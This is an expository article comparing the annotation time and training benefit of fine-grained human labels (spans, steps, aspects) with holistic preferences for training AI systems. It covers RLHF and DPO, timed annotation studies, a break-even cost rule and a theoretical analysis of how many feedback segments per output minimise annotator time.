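# What Fine-Grained Human Labels Cost and What They Buy, Compared with Holistic Labels

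## Fine-grained labels, holistic labels and how to compare their cost

In AI training, a human label is a person's recorded judgement of a system's output, such as an answer, a summary or a picture. Developers collect these labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. Lambert gives much the same explanation in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback.

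A holistic label is one judgement about a whole output by the person labelling it (the annotator), such as a preference between two answers, an overall rating, or a verdict of right or wrong on a final answer. A fine-grained label is a judgement about a part or an aspect of an output. Fine-grained labels carry more information, and one would expect them to take more of the annotator's time. Researchers have measured both the extra time and the benefit in quite different ways, so the units need checking before results are compared.

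Suppose that someone asks a chatbot for the average speed of a train that covers 60 km in 45 minutes. The right answer is 80 km/h. The chatbot replies:

> Forty-five minutes is three quarters of an hour. Speed is distance divided by time. Sixty divided by 0.75 is 90. So the train's average speed is 90 km/h. Trains are also kinder to the climate than planes.

An annotator could label this reply in any of four ways.

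| Type of label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Preference (holistic) | Another reply, which gives 80 km/h, is better than this one |
| Span labels | "is 90": calculation error. The sentence about planes: irrelevant |
| Step labels | Steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong, step 4 wrong because it repeats the error |
| Aspect labels | Accuracy 1 out of 5, relevance 4 out of 5, clarity 5 out of 5 |

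The preference label doesn't show whether the arithmetic or the remark about the climate decided the choice. Step labels locate the mistake exactly, but they don't cover the climate remark because it isn't a reasoning step. Aspect labels rate accuracy and relevance separately, but they don't show where the response fell short on either.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, classes the trade-off between the richness and efficiency of feedback as fundamental. Comparing two outputs is easy, but the result doesn't show how much better the winner is. In the survey's example, an evaluator always gives outputs of type A a value of 1. The evaluator gives outputs of type B a value of 10 in 40% of cases and, having overlooked their merit, 0 in the other 60%. A wins 60% of comparisons, although B averages 4. Scores on a scale would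 reveal B's higher average, but they take more mental effort and annotators use the scale differently. Choosing from a fixed list of options takes little effort but goes wrong when the list lacks the option the annotator needs, which can happen with any list of error types or aspects.

### How labels become a training signal

The usual route from labels to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. With preference labels the training data are preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt with a record of which is better. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) summarises it, uses a loss that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

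loss = −log σ( R(better output) − R(worse output) )

R is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the two outputs have equal scores, the probability is 0.5. If the chosen output scores 2 points higher, it is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices more probable.

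The policy, the model that the developers want to improve, then writes an output, and the reward model scores it in place of the annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less so. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the text fluent.

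Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy as its own reward model instead of training a separate one. An output's implied score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. If the policy doubles an output's probability, the implied score rises by 0.69 times that factor. DPO puts these scores into the pairwise loss above, so each preference pair changes the policy directly.

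In ordinary RLHF the policy receives one number per output, on the last token, and zero on every earlier token. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, found that the pipelines for language models relied mainly on such sparse, end-of-output rewards. The reply about the train might receive −1 on the word "planes". That number doesn't identify the division in the third sentence as the cause, so the algorithm has to find the connection statistically, over many outputs. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, met the same difficulty when they trained classifiers on film reviews. They called it a credit assignment problem, because many features of an example could be responsible for its label and a learner needs a lot of data to work out which ones were.

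Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, spread the reward across the output instead. They divided each output into segments, such as sentences, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. They multiplied each segment's score by a weight for that kind of error and assigned it to the segment's last token, so that the penalty fell close to the mistake. In the train example, a factual reward model might give +1, +1, −1 and −1 to the first four sentences, and a relevance model might give −1 to the fifth. In mathematics, process supervision follows the same idea by training on whether each step is right, while outcome supervision trains on whether the final answer is right.

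The format of the labels and the format of the reward can vary independently. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected span labels but used no segment rewards. Their annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in a response, and the model rewrote the disliked spans one at a time. Each version formed a preference pair with the version before it, for training with DPO or a similar method. Conversely, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* presents a method that learns a reward for every token from outcome labels alone. A gain from dense rewards therefore doesn't prove that dense labels are worth paying for.

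### What one item costs

An annotator spends time on each item reading, judging and marking. Reading covers the prompt, the output or outputs, and any source documents. Judging is making the decision. Marking is recording details by highlighting passages, choosing error types or filling in scores. A project also has fixed costs that hardly depend on the number of items: writing guidelines, training annotators, paying for duplicate labels to check agreement, and discarding early work.

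Raters need some minimum time to understand even a short item before they can judge it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short video clips of a learning agent's behaviour, some of them from Atari games. For the shortest clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, whereas for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. The simplest economic case for fine-grained labels is that once someone has paid a rater to understand an item, it makes sense to collect more than one bit of information about it.

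Zaidan and colleagues tested the overlap between the components directly. They had annotators judge some film reviews as positive or negative, mark the passages that supported the verdict in others that were already labeled, and do both on a third set. All four annotators did both jobs together faster than they did the two separately. Anyone who judges a review has already read it and found some reasons for the verdict, so marking only makes those reasons explicit.

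A holistic label takes time r to read the item and j to judge it, and a fine-grained label adds time m for marking. If the judgement stays the same, the fine-grained label takes 1 + m/(r + j) times as long, so the same marking time adds proportionally more to quick items than to slow ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a large collection of preference pairs, puts the time per pair between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Twelve seconds of marking would add 4% to the time for the slowest pairs and 120% to the time for the fastest. Aspect labels can take longer than this formula gives, because each aspect may need a fresh judgement, in which case j grows with the number of aspects.

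Reported times per item rarely include fixed costs, which can be considerable. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 submissions to a qualification task to select 15 workers, and had two workers label each of 300 examples. CH-Wang and colleagues first ran a pilot in which three annotators marked up 100 responses, and used the results to list 39 reasons for liking or disliking a passage. They then had all their annotators label a common set of 100 items. Holistic labels have fixed costs as well. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the first weeks are for calibration and a larger share of the early batches is likely to be discarded. Fine-grained labels mostly add the cost of designing the scheme. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own error types and its own unit of text, and that defining them takes manual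 effort.

### Three meanings of efficiency

Claims that fine-grained labels are "more efficient" can refer to any of three quantities. Label efficiency is the quality gained per label or per labelled output. Hour efficiency is the quality gained per hour of annotator time. Training-step efficiency is the quality gained per step of policy training, and it does not measure annotator time.

Wu and colleagues compared holistic and fine-grained rewards for reducing toxic language in a model that continued web text. Both rewards came from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector that others had trained on millions of human-labelled examples, so neither version needed new labels. In the holistic version, the detector scored the finished text. In the fine-grained version, it scored the text after every sentence and rewarded the drop in toxicity, so a sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6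 would earn −0.5. Toxicity fell in fewer training steps with the sentence rewards, which they describe as better sample efficiency. The only extra requirement was more calls to the detector.

Fine-grained labels can reduce the number of labeled items a model needs but increase the total annotation time. For example, a reward model might reach the same accuracy with 1,000 preferences or 500 sets of aspect scores. If a preference takes one minute and a set of scores takes three, the preferences take just under 17 hours and the aspect scores take 25.

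Counting training examples can instead make fine-grained labels look more efficient than they are. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, each item can produce an average of 10.4 preference pairs, one from the annotator's comparison of two responses and one for each disliked span in either response. A plain comparison takes only slightly less time but yields one pair, so fine-grained labeling takes less than a ninth as long per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be worth less for training than others. Ten pairs from one marked-up item share a prompt and much of their text, so ten pairs from ten prompts would probably teach a model more.

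Which method performs best can depend on how cost is measured. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, showed this for strategies that select which sentences annotators should label next. They replaced the usual assumption that every sentence costs the same with an hourly cost model from a timed user study. For images, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, plotted the same reward models against both the number of labelled images and the estimated annotation cost. That is good practice, although their estimate assumed that every aspect costs the same, which their own timings of human evaluators did not support.

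### The break-even rule

Let a fine-grained item take c_f seconds and a holistic item c_h seconds. Let n_f and n_h be the numbers of items that each format needs to reach the same quality. The total times are n_f × c_f and n_h × c_h, so the fine-grained format saves time only when

n_f × c_f < n_h × c_h

and, after dividing both sides by n_h × c_f, when

n_f / n_h < c_h / c_f

The left side reflects the benefit of the extra detail, and the right side reflects the extra time it takes. In real studies, fine-grained labels take anywhere from almost no extra time per item to several times more. A format that is 10% slower has c_h/c_f = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so it must cut the number of items needed by about 9% to break even. A format that takes 3.5 times as long has c_h/c_f = 1/3.5, or about 0.29, and must cut the number by about 71%. If the fine-grained format also needs better-paid annotators,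 multiplying each c by the matching wage makes the rule compare money instead of time.

Now let F be the extra fixed time that the fine-grained format requires beyond what the holistic one would need anyway. The condition becomes

n_f / n_h < c_h / c_f − F / (n_h × c_f)

F matters a lot to small projects and very little to large ones. The table assumes two minutes per holistic item and an extra fixed cost of 40 hours, about one working week for one person. It shows how much the fine-grained format must reduce the number of items to break even.

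| Holistic items needed for the target quality | Fine-grained item 10% slower | Fine-grained item 3.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | cannot break even | cannot break even |
| 10,000 | 20% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 72% |
| Any number, no extra fixed cost | 9% | 71% |

In the first row, the holistic project takes 33 hours in total, less than the fixed time for fine-grained labeling. For the fast format with 10,000 items, the fixed time more than doubles the saving the format must achieve. For the slow format, time per item makes up most of the total almost from the start, so a better interface would help far more than shorter guidelines.

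The ratio n_f/n_h may change with the target quality. Experiments also tend to compare quality at a fixed number of hours, whereas the rule compares the hours needed to reach a fixed quality. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), people ranked whole groups of examples with the help of a visual display. This method tended to do much better than ordinary pairwise comparisons when human time was short, but with far more human time the comparisons approached the same performance. A test at that large budget would show hardly any gap, even though the new method reached that level with much less human time.

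### What a fair comparison needs

The same people should give both kinds of label, because annotators differ widely in speed. Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators averaged between 0.46 and 1.73 minutes to judge a film review as positive or negative. A nearly fourfold difference like that between two groups of annotators would hide a 10% difference between formats. Practice matters too. In *The many benefits of annotator rationales for relevance judgments*, a study of more than 10,000 ratings of web pages, experienced crowd workers took no longer when they also gave reasons for their ratings. Novices might well have taken longer. In the controlled part of their study, Zaidan and colleagues mixed the documents for their three tasks together so that no task benefited from coming last.

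Both formats should also cover the same outputs, and the comparison should state its unit. Wu and colleagues report about six minutes per question for either format, but their fine-grained labels covered one output per question, while the preferences covered four outputs and so six possible pairs. Each pairwise preference therefore took about a minute. Time per question is the right measure for someone with a fixed set of questions, while time per pair is closer to what someone needs if they can generate prompts freely and want as many comparisons as possible.

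Each format should get the same number of annotator hours, with fixed costs and discarded work counted for both. Studies miss this condition most easily because it is simpler to match training sets by size than by cost. Measuring annotation time also involves choices. CH-Wang and colleagues logged the time spent on each item and dropped extreme values to limit the influence of breaks. This is reasonable, but it leaves out any real fatigue that the harder format might cause.

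The final test should favour neither format, which is hard to achieve. Wu and colleagues evaluated their models mostly by having the same workers mark error spans under the protocol that had produced the fine-grained training labels. This favours the fine-grained format, though they also asked for an overall comparison. The main test by Collins and colleagues had the opposite bias, because it measured how well each reward model predicted overall human ratings of the kind that the holistic model had trained on. They added a fresh human evaluation partly for that reason. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test signal, so their failures will tend to coincide. An annotator who overlooks a subtle factual error during labelling will probably overlook it again during the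 evaluation, whichever format is in use.

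## Timed studies of what marking errors adds to an annotator's work

An annotator who rejects a translation because of one wrong word has already found that word, and clicking on it takes a second or two. Marking takes longer when the annotator could have reached the verdict without finding every fault, because the marks require extra reading or checking. It also takes longer when the annotator has to write something, such as a corrected sentence. The marking time m therefore depends less on the number of clicks than on how much of the searching a holistic label already involves. Many timed studies compare marking with something other than a plain holistic label, which limits what they can show about how much time marking adds.

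### Highlighting the reasons for a verdict

The film-review study by Zaidan and colleagues measured this extra time directly. Two of its four annotators were paid students and two were on the research team. The researchers told annotators to highlight enough passages to support the verdict convincingly but not to go out of their way to mark everything, and let them skim sections such as plot summaries. The table shows the published rates converted from minutes per kilobyte to seconds per review of average length (4.1 KB, or roughly 700 words).

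| Annotator | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights | Ratio | Passages highlighted per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 62 s | 98 s | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 28 s | 124 s | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Researcher 1 | 37 s | 71 s | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Researcher 2 | 104 s | 248 s | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. The extra time works out to 5 to 13 seconds per highlighted passage. The two annotators who marked the most passages spent an extra 96 and 144 seconds per review, compared with 34 and 36 for the other two.

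Student 2's ratio of 4.5 is high mainly because the plain verdict took only 28 seconds. At that pace, Student 2 was getting through the review at about 1,500 words a minute, which is skimming. Student 2 could probably tell whether a review was favourable without locating ten separate passages, so the highlighting added reading as well as clicks. This does not fit the idea that anyone who gives a verdict has already found the reasons for it.

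To measure the benefit, another member of the team highlighted 1,800 reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 1,600 of them. For each highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. The next table gives annotation time as the equivalent number of plain verdicts, assuming that highlighting doubles the time per review.

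| Reviews in training | Of which highlighted | Cost in plain verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

Someone with 800 plain verdicts and time for 800 more can gain 1.6 points of accuracy by labeling new reviews, or 2.4 points by highlighting the old ones. Highlighting only half of the old reviews gains 2.3 points in half the time. Labeling 800 reviews and highlighting 400 of them therefore gives higher accuracy than labeling 1,600 without highlights, and takes a quarter less time. The time saving disappears if highlighting triples the time per review, and at Student 2's ratio the 800 reviews with 400 highlighted would take as long as 2,200 plain ones.

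The two options differ by only 0.7 points, though, on a test set of 200 reviews, and nobody timed the person who highlighted the training set. Zaidan and colleagues offer the time saving only as a hypothesis. They also expect the overhead to be lower in many other tasks, because in this one the verdict on a whole document is quick to record and has many reasons behind it.

Their classifier looked only at which words occur in a review, so it had a lot to learn from highlights. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, tried the idea on neural language models with two text classification tasks and six datasets. During training, they penalized the model when the words that most influenced its decision differed from the words that people had highlighted. This made little difference on test data that resembled the training data, the only kind Zaidan and colleagues had tested. It produced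 large gains on unfamiliar data, where they found that time spent on highlighting helped more than time spent on extra labels. Whether highlighting is worth the time may therefore depend on how far the model's eventual inputs differ from the labelled ones.

### Marking wrong words against correcting them

Translation agencies usually improve machine translations by having people correct them. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked whether it would be enough to mark the wrong words. They recruited 10 native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. Each worked on 300 sentences from TED talks, machine-translated from English into German. They corrected the first 100, marked the wrong words in the next 100, and chose between the two methods for each of the last 100.

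Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Corrections took 0.6 actions per character, compared with 0.03 for marks. In a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths, the gap was 42 seconds per sentence. Combined with the fivefold ratio, this implies about 10 seconds to mark a sentence and a little over 50 to correct it. Annotators have to read the English and the German for either task, so most of the gap is probably time spent working out a better wording and typing it.

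Some of the gap may come from annotators checking less carefully when they only need to click. They changed more than twice as many words when correcting as they flagged when marking, and they left 26% of sentences unmarked but only 0.3% unedited. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler found that correctors often rewrote translations that were already adequate. They also note that a mark cannot show a missing word or wrong word order, so annotators could not mark some real errors. The study can't separate these explanations from less careful checking.

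Annotators agreed less about marks than about corrections. The researchers reduced each annotation to the share of words marked or changed, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha between annotators was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. When the same person annotated a sentence twice, alpha was 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections.

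The order of the tasks favoured marking, since everyone corrected 100 sentences before marking any. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold difference, but it could explain part of it. In the last 100 sentences the annotators chose marking 62% of the time, most often when the errors were wrong words rather than omissions or bad word order. Yet 60% of them said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though the pay was a flat €100, so marking earned them more per hour.

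The second half of the study tested how useful the annotations were for training. The researchers further trained a general translation model on about 1,040 sentences from each task. For the marked sentences, training raised the probability of the unmarked words and lowered that of the marked words. The table gives results on 1,043 other sentences. TER measures the editing needed to turn the output into a reference translation, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the reference, so higher is better.

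| Further training on | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marked words | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Randomly marked words | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, calculated from the marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Marks and corrections differed significantly only on METEOR. One fifth of the corrections took about as long to collect as all the marks, so comparing those two rows comes closest to measuring gains per hour of annotation. In that comparison, marks were better by half a point on TER and BLEU and tied on METEOR. Three bilingual raters also compared 120 translations from each of the two fully trained models with the starting model's translations. They judged the trained model's translation at least as good in 64% of cases after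 training on marks and 65% after training on corrections.

Two other rows make the marks look less valuable. Random marks produced 0.5 of the 1.2-point improvement in TER, so a good part of the gain did not depend on the annotators' judgement of individual words. When the researchers replaced the word marks with a single score per sentence, based on the share of words marked, the improvement shrank by only 0.2 points, so knowing exactly where the errors were added very little. A quick overall rating might have worked almost as well if annotators' ratings were as accurate as the scores calculated from their marks, but the study did not test this.

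The researchers also plotted quality against total annotation time and judged marks more efficient from about 20,000 seconds (5.5 hours) onward. This is hard to reconcile with the average times, which imply that marking all the sentences took around three hours. The plotted times may include pauses.

The paper's conclusion states that marking errors took "several orders of magnitude" less effort than correcting them. Its own measurements show a factor of 5 in time and 20 in clicks and keystrokes, and even the larger figure is little more than one order of magnitude. More importantly, the study did not time an overall rating, so it can't show how much time marking adds to one.

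### Ratings and comparisons of whole sentences

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied holistic labels for translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, but they reported no times. Sixteen students rated 800 translated sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same sentences in pairs. The students found comparing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 on average against 4.8 for rating, where 10 meant very easy.

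Agreement between raters was about the same for ratings (alpha 0.23) and comparisons (0.24). Adjusting for each person's use of the scale raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), reports agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but only after the researchers dropped raters who contradicted themselves too often. That left 8 of the 16 raters for ratings and 5 of the 14 for comparisons. A project that filters raters this way still has to pay for the hours it discards.

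Scores from the reward model trained on ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with translation quality, against 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparisons model. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an e-commerce site had failed, and the researchers suspected that those ratings were too unreliable. If so, a few hundred careful labels were more useful than a very large number collected at almost no cost.

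The students also reported that the hardest part of rating was weighing different types of error against each other and judging long sentences with a few essential errors. They had evidently found the errors before choosing a rating. Marking those errors would add some clicks but remove the weighing, so marking a short sentence might take hardly longer than rating it.

### Reading and checking that a verdict does not need

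*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that tests whether models can support their answers with the right evidence, required annotators to mark all the relevant evidence in a document. This took an average of 5 minutes per film review, compared with between 1.2 and 4.1 minutes for Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, who could stop once they had marked enough to justify a verdict. Documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens took 21 minutes, though this figure comes from a crowdsourcing platform's clock, which may count idle time. Medical professionals needed 31 minutes per medical document. The film review comparison is rough because different people did the work, but it fits the view that the slow part of marking is finding the last few passages.

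Searching also accounted for most of the work for crowd workers in *Calpric* (2020), a study of how to label privacy policies. Some workers labelled short segments that the researchers had already cut out. Others had to find the relevant passages in a full policy and label them, which took 4.3 times as long per label. This second group also agreed with each other less, often because they disagreed about where a passage began and ended. After the researchers discarded unacceptable labels, the cost per label was 5.2 times as high. Many workers searched for keywords to find easy passages, so their labels were probably also less representative.

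Checking facts can take more work than finding the passage to mark. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators whether each clause in a long summary was faithful to its source, either a science fiction story or a biomedical article. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words and the stories about 5,000. In a timed test on the stories, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. They said that wrong clauses were especially laborious, because they had to search the whole source to be sure that nothing in it supported the clause. Someone who rates the whole summary may not need such a search, since one clear error is enough to rule out a perfect score.

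Clause judgements were also more consistent. On a 100-point scale, different annotators' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 with whole-summary ratings and 7.8 with clause judgements. Averaging about three people's whole-summary ratings would give the same consistency as one clause-by-clause annotator. Clause judgements could therefore take up to about three times as long per summary and still be as consistent for the same total annotator time. Krishna and colleagues did not time the whole-summary ratings, so it is unknown whether clause judgements stay under that limit. Both formats ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, so the extra detail is less useful to someone who only wants to know which system is best.

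Highlighting errors adds little time when annotators already have to read at length and carefully to reach a verdict. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long answers, it raised the time per item from 419 to 455 seconds.

### Labelling part of a long output

If each mark needs its own search, annotators could save time by labelling only part of the output. Krishna and colleagues simulated this by taking the full set of clause judgements and keeping a random half for each summary. The scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 would mean an identical ranking). These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the half is part of the full set. The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. With 30% or less of the clauses labelled, the scores for the biomedical summaries varied more between annotators than whole-summary ratings did.

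Nobody timed an annotator who judged only half of the clauses, but the time saved would probably be less than half. The first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each, because annotators were still getting to know the story. If a summary has 20 clauses, and the first five take 116 seconds each and the others 40, judging all of them takes just under 20 minutes and judging ten takes 13, about two thirds as long. With a spread 30 to 40% larger, it takes 1.7 to 2 half-annotations to match the precision of one full annotation. On these assumptions, partial labelling saves no time if the aim is an accurate score for each summary, but it is useful when a project would rather have rough scores for more summaries.

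*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) tested selective labelling with 25 people, on a task quite unlike marking errors. Participants played a two-minute shooting game, then watched a replay while recording how their excitement had changed during the game. In one condition they labelled the whole replay. In two others they labelled only clips around the moments where a model predicted their excitement would change direction, and the software filled in the rest with straight lines. The order of the conditions varied between participants, which avoids the practice problem in the translation study.

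The selected clips covered an average of 68% of each session. Participants label at the speed of the video, so labelling takes at least that long. Without any introduction to the clips, many participants found them too short to react to, and 12 of the 25 called this the worst method. When they could watch each clip before labelling it, 16 called it the best. With these previews, they reported less mental and physical effort than with full labelling, and more confidence in their labels. But the previews doubled the viewing time, so the total could reach 136% of the session. Previews can save time overall only when the clips cover less than half of the session, which happened in 3 of 50 sessions.

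The quality of the partial labels is also uncertain. Moon and colleagues cut each participant's full recording down to selected clips, rebuilt the missing parts and compared the result with the original. The two agreed moderately, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Like the test with half of the clauses, this compares labels with a subset of themselves rather than with labels given independently.

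In both studies, selecting parts of the material reduced the labelling but not the effort of understanding the context. Annotators still needed to know the story before they could judge a clause, and players still needed to recall what was happening in the game. Only one of the 25 players objected to the extra time the previews took. Annotators' impressions of a format's demands are therefore a poor substitute for timing their work.

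## What theory predicts about the number of labels needed

The timed studies measure one side of the break-even rule, the time per item. Theory predicts the other side, n_f/n_h, which is the ratio of the numbers of items that the two formats need. The information in a single label is usually measured in bits. The answer to a yes/no question carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely, because a guess would often have been right. A verdict of right or wrong therefore carries at most 1 bit.

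Suppose instead that the annotator names the first wrong step in a ten-step solution. Half of all solutions are wrong, and the first error is equally likely to fall on any step. "No error" then has a probability of 0.5, and each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.05. The information in the label is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible answers:

0.5 × log₂(2) + 10 × 0.05 × log₂(20) = 0.5 + 2.16 ≈ 2.7 bits

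If only the number of bits in a label mattered, naming the step would be worthwhile if it took less than 2.7 times as long as giving a verdict. That limit changes with the quality of the solutions.

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Verdict | First wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2.7 bits | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.5 bits | 7.4 |

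By this measure, step labels are easier to justify for a weak model than for a strong one. The figures are upper bounds because they assume that annotators make no mistakes. An annotator who gives the wrong verdict at random one time in ten provides only 0.53 bits of information per verdict, out of a possible 1.

Labels with more bits do not always make learning faster, because a learner can sometimes work out the details from cruder labels. Suppose each solution uses two of three methods, A, B and C, and each method always contributes the same number of points. If a solution with A and B scores 3, one with A and C scores 2, and one with B and C scores 1, then A must be worth 2 points, B 1 and C 0. The learner can work this out from the three scores without any step labels. Step labels would give the same values from only two solutions, but the annotator would have to make four marks instead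 of giving three scores.

### One verdict on a long stretch

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how the number of labels per output affects learning. An agent works through episodes of H steps; for a language model, an episode would be one output. Each step earns a reward between −r_max and r_max, which the agent cannot see. Du and colleagues divide each episode into m equal segments and give the agent one label per segment, so the labels range from one for the whole episode (m = 1) to one for every step (m = H). Here m counts segments, not seconds of marking.

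They considered two kinds of label. A binary label is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is σ of the segment's total reward, where σ is the same function as in the loss for preference pairs. A sum label is the segment's total reward plus random noise from each step. They measured learning by regret, the reward the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best possible policy.

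For binary labels, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's regret that contains the factor exp(H·r_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r_max is the maximum reward per step and m is the number of labels per episode. They also prove that on some problems no algorithm can avoid almost the same exponential growth. For episodes of 24 steps with r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 403 with one label per episode, 20 with two and 4.5 with four.

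The cause is the shape of σ, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose the best policy earns the full 12 points per episode and a slightly worse one earns 10.8. If one label covers the whole episode, the best policy gets a thumbs down 6 times in a million and the worse one 20 times in a million. After 10,000 labels, probably neither policy would have received a thumbs down. If each of four segments gets its own label, the policies earn 3 and 2.7 points per segment and get a thumbs down on 4.7% and 6.3% of them. A few thousand labels would then be enough to tell the policies apart.

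With sum labels, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. If each step adds noise with variance 1, the total for 24 steps has variance 24. If the steps are split into four segments, each segment total has variance 6, and their sum still has variance 24. The agent's performance depends only on its expected total per episode, so knowing the segment totals helps little. In the upper bound, m appears only inside a logarithm, and the matching lower bound does not contain it.

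Du and colleagues also ran simulations with 100-step episodes, r_max = 0.5 and between 1 and 100 segments. With binary labels, regret fell rapidly as they added segments and grew extremely fast as they cut the number from 20 to one. The theoretical factor rises from 3.5 at 20 segments to 72 billion at one, which is more reward than the agent could lose in the 30,000 simulated episodes, so the formula can't predict the actual size of the loss at m = 1. With sum labels, regret barely changed. The simulated problems were tiny, with nine states and five actions for binary labels and only three states for sum labels.

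A right-or-wrong verdict is a binary label. Real scores, such as a rating out of five, convey more than a binary label but much less than an exact total.

### How many segments are worth the time

The exponential factor on its own favors cutting outputs as finely as possible, but the bounds for binary labels also contain √m, which favors coarser segments. Each label has its own randomness, which does not shrink along with the segment. A single step worth 0.5 points, judged alone, would get a thumbs up 62% of the time, which is close to chance.

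Leaving out constants and an arbitrarily small correction to the exponent, Du and colleagues' lower bound is √(mK) × exp(H·r_max/2m). Dividing by K gives the average loss per output. Fixing that loss at some acceptable level and solving for K gives the number of outputs required:

outputs needed ∝ m × exp(H·r_max / m)

Now suppose that the annotator spends a seconds reading each output, however many segments it has, and b seconds on each label. The total annotator time is then

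annotator time ∝ (a + m·b) × m × exp(H·r_max / m)

The table applies both formulas with H·r_max = 12, assuming 60 seconds to read each output and 10 seconds per label. Values in the last two columns are relative to the lowest value in each column.

| Segments | exp(H·r_max/2m) | Outputs needed | Annotator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 4,990 | 2,270 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 13 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
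| 6 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Using 12 segments minimizes the number of outputs needed, but using eight minimizes annotator time. In general, the number of segments that minimizes annotator time is H·r_max/(1 + φ), where φ is the share of that time spent labelling rather than reading. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, accounting for labelling time can at most halve the best number. Using too few segments wastes more time than using too many. A quarter of the best number takes 13 times as much annotator time as the optimum, while three times the best number takes 2.4 times as much.

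The formula also gives the best segment length. At that length, a perfect segment earns 1 + φ points (between 1 and 2) and gets a thumbs up 73% to 88% of the time. If annotators approve almost every segment, the segments are probably too long for a yes/no label to teach the model much. With sum labels, it is best to collect one label per output, because extra labels take time and hardly reduce the number of outputs needed.

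This calculation is only a rough guide, because a lower bound describes the hardest problems and the upper bound for Du and colleagues' algorithm contains other terms that also change with m.

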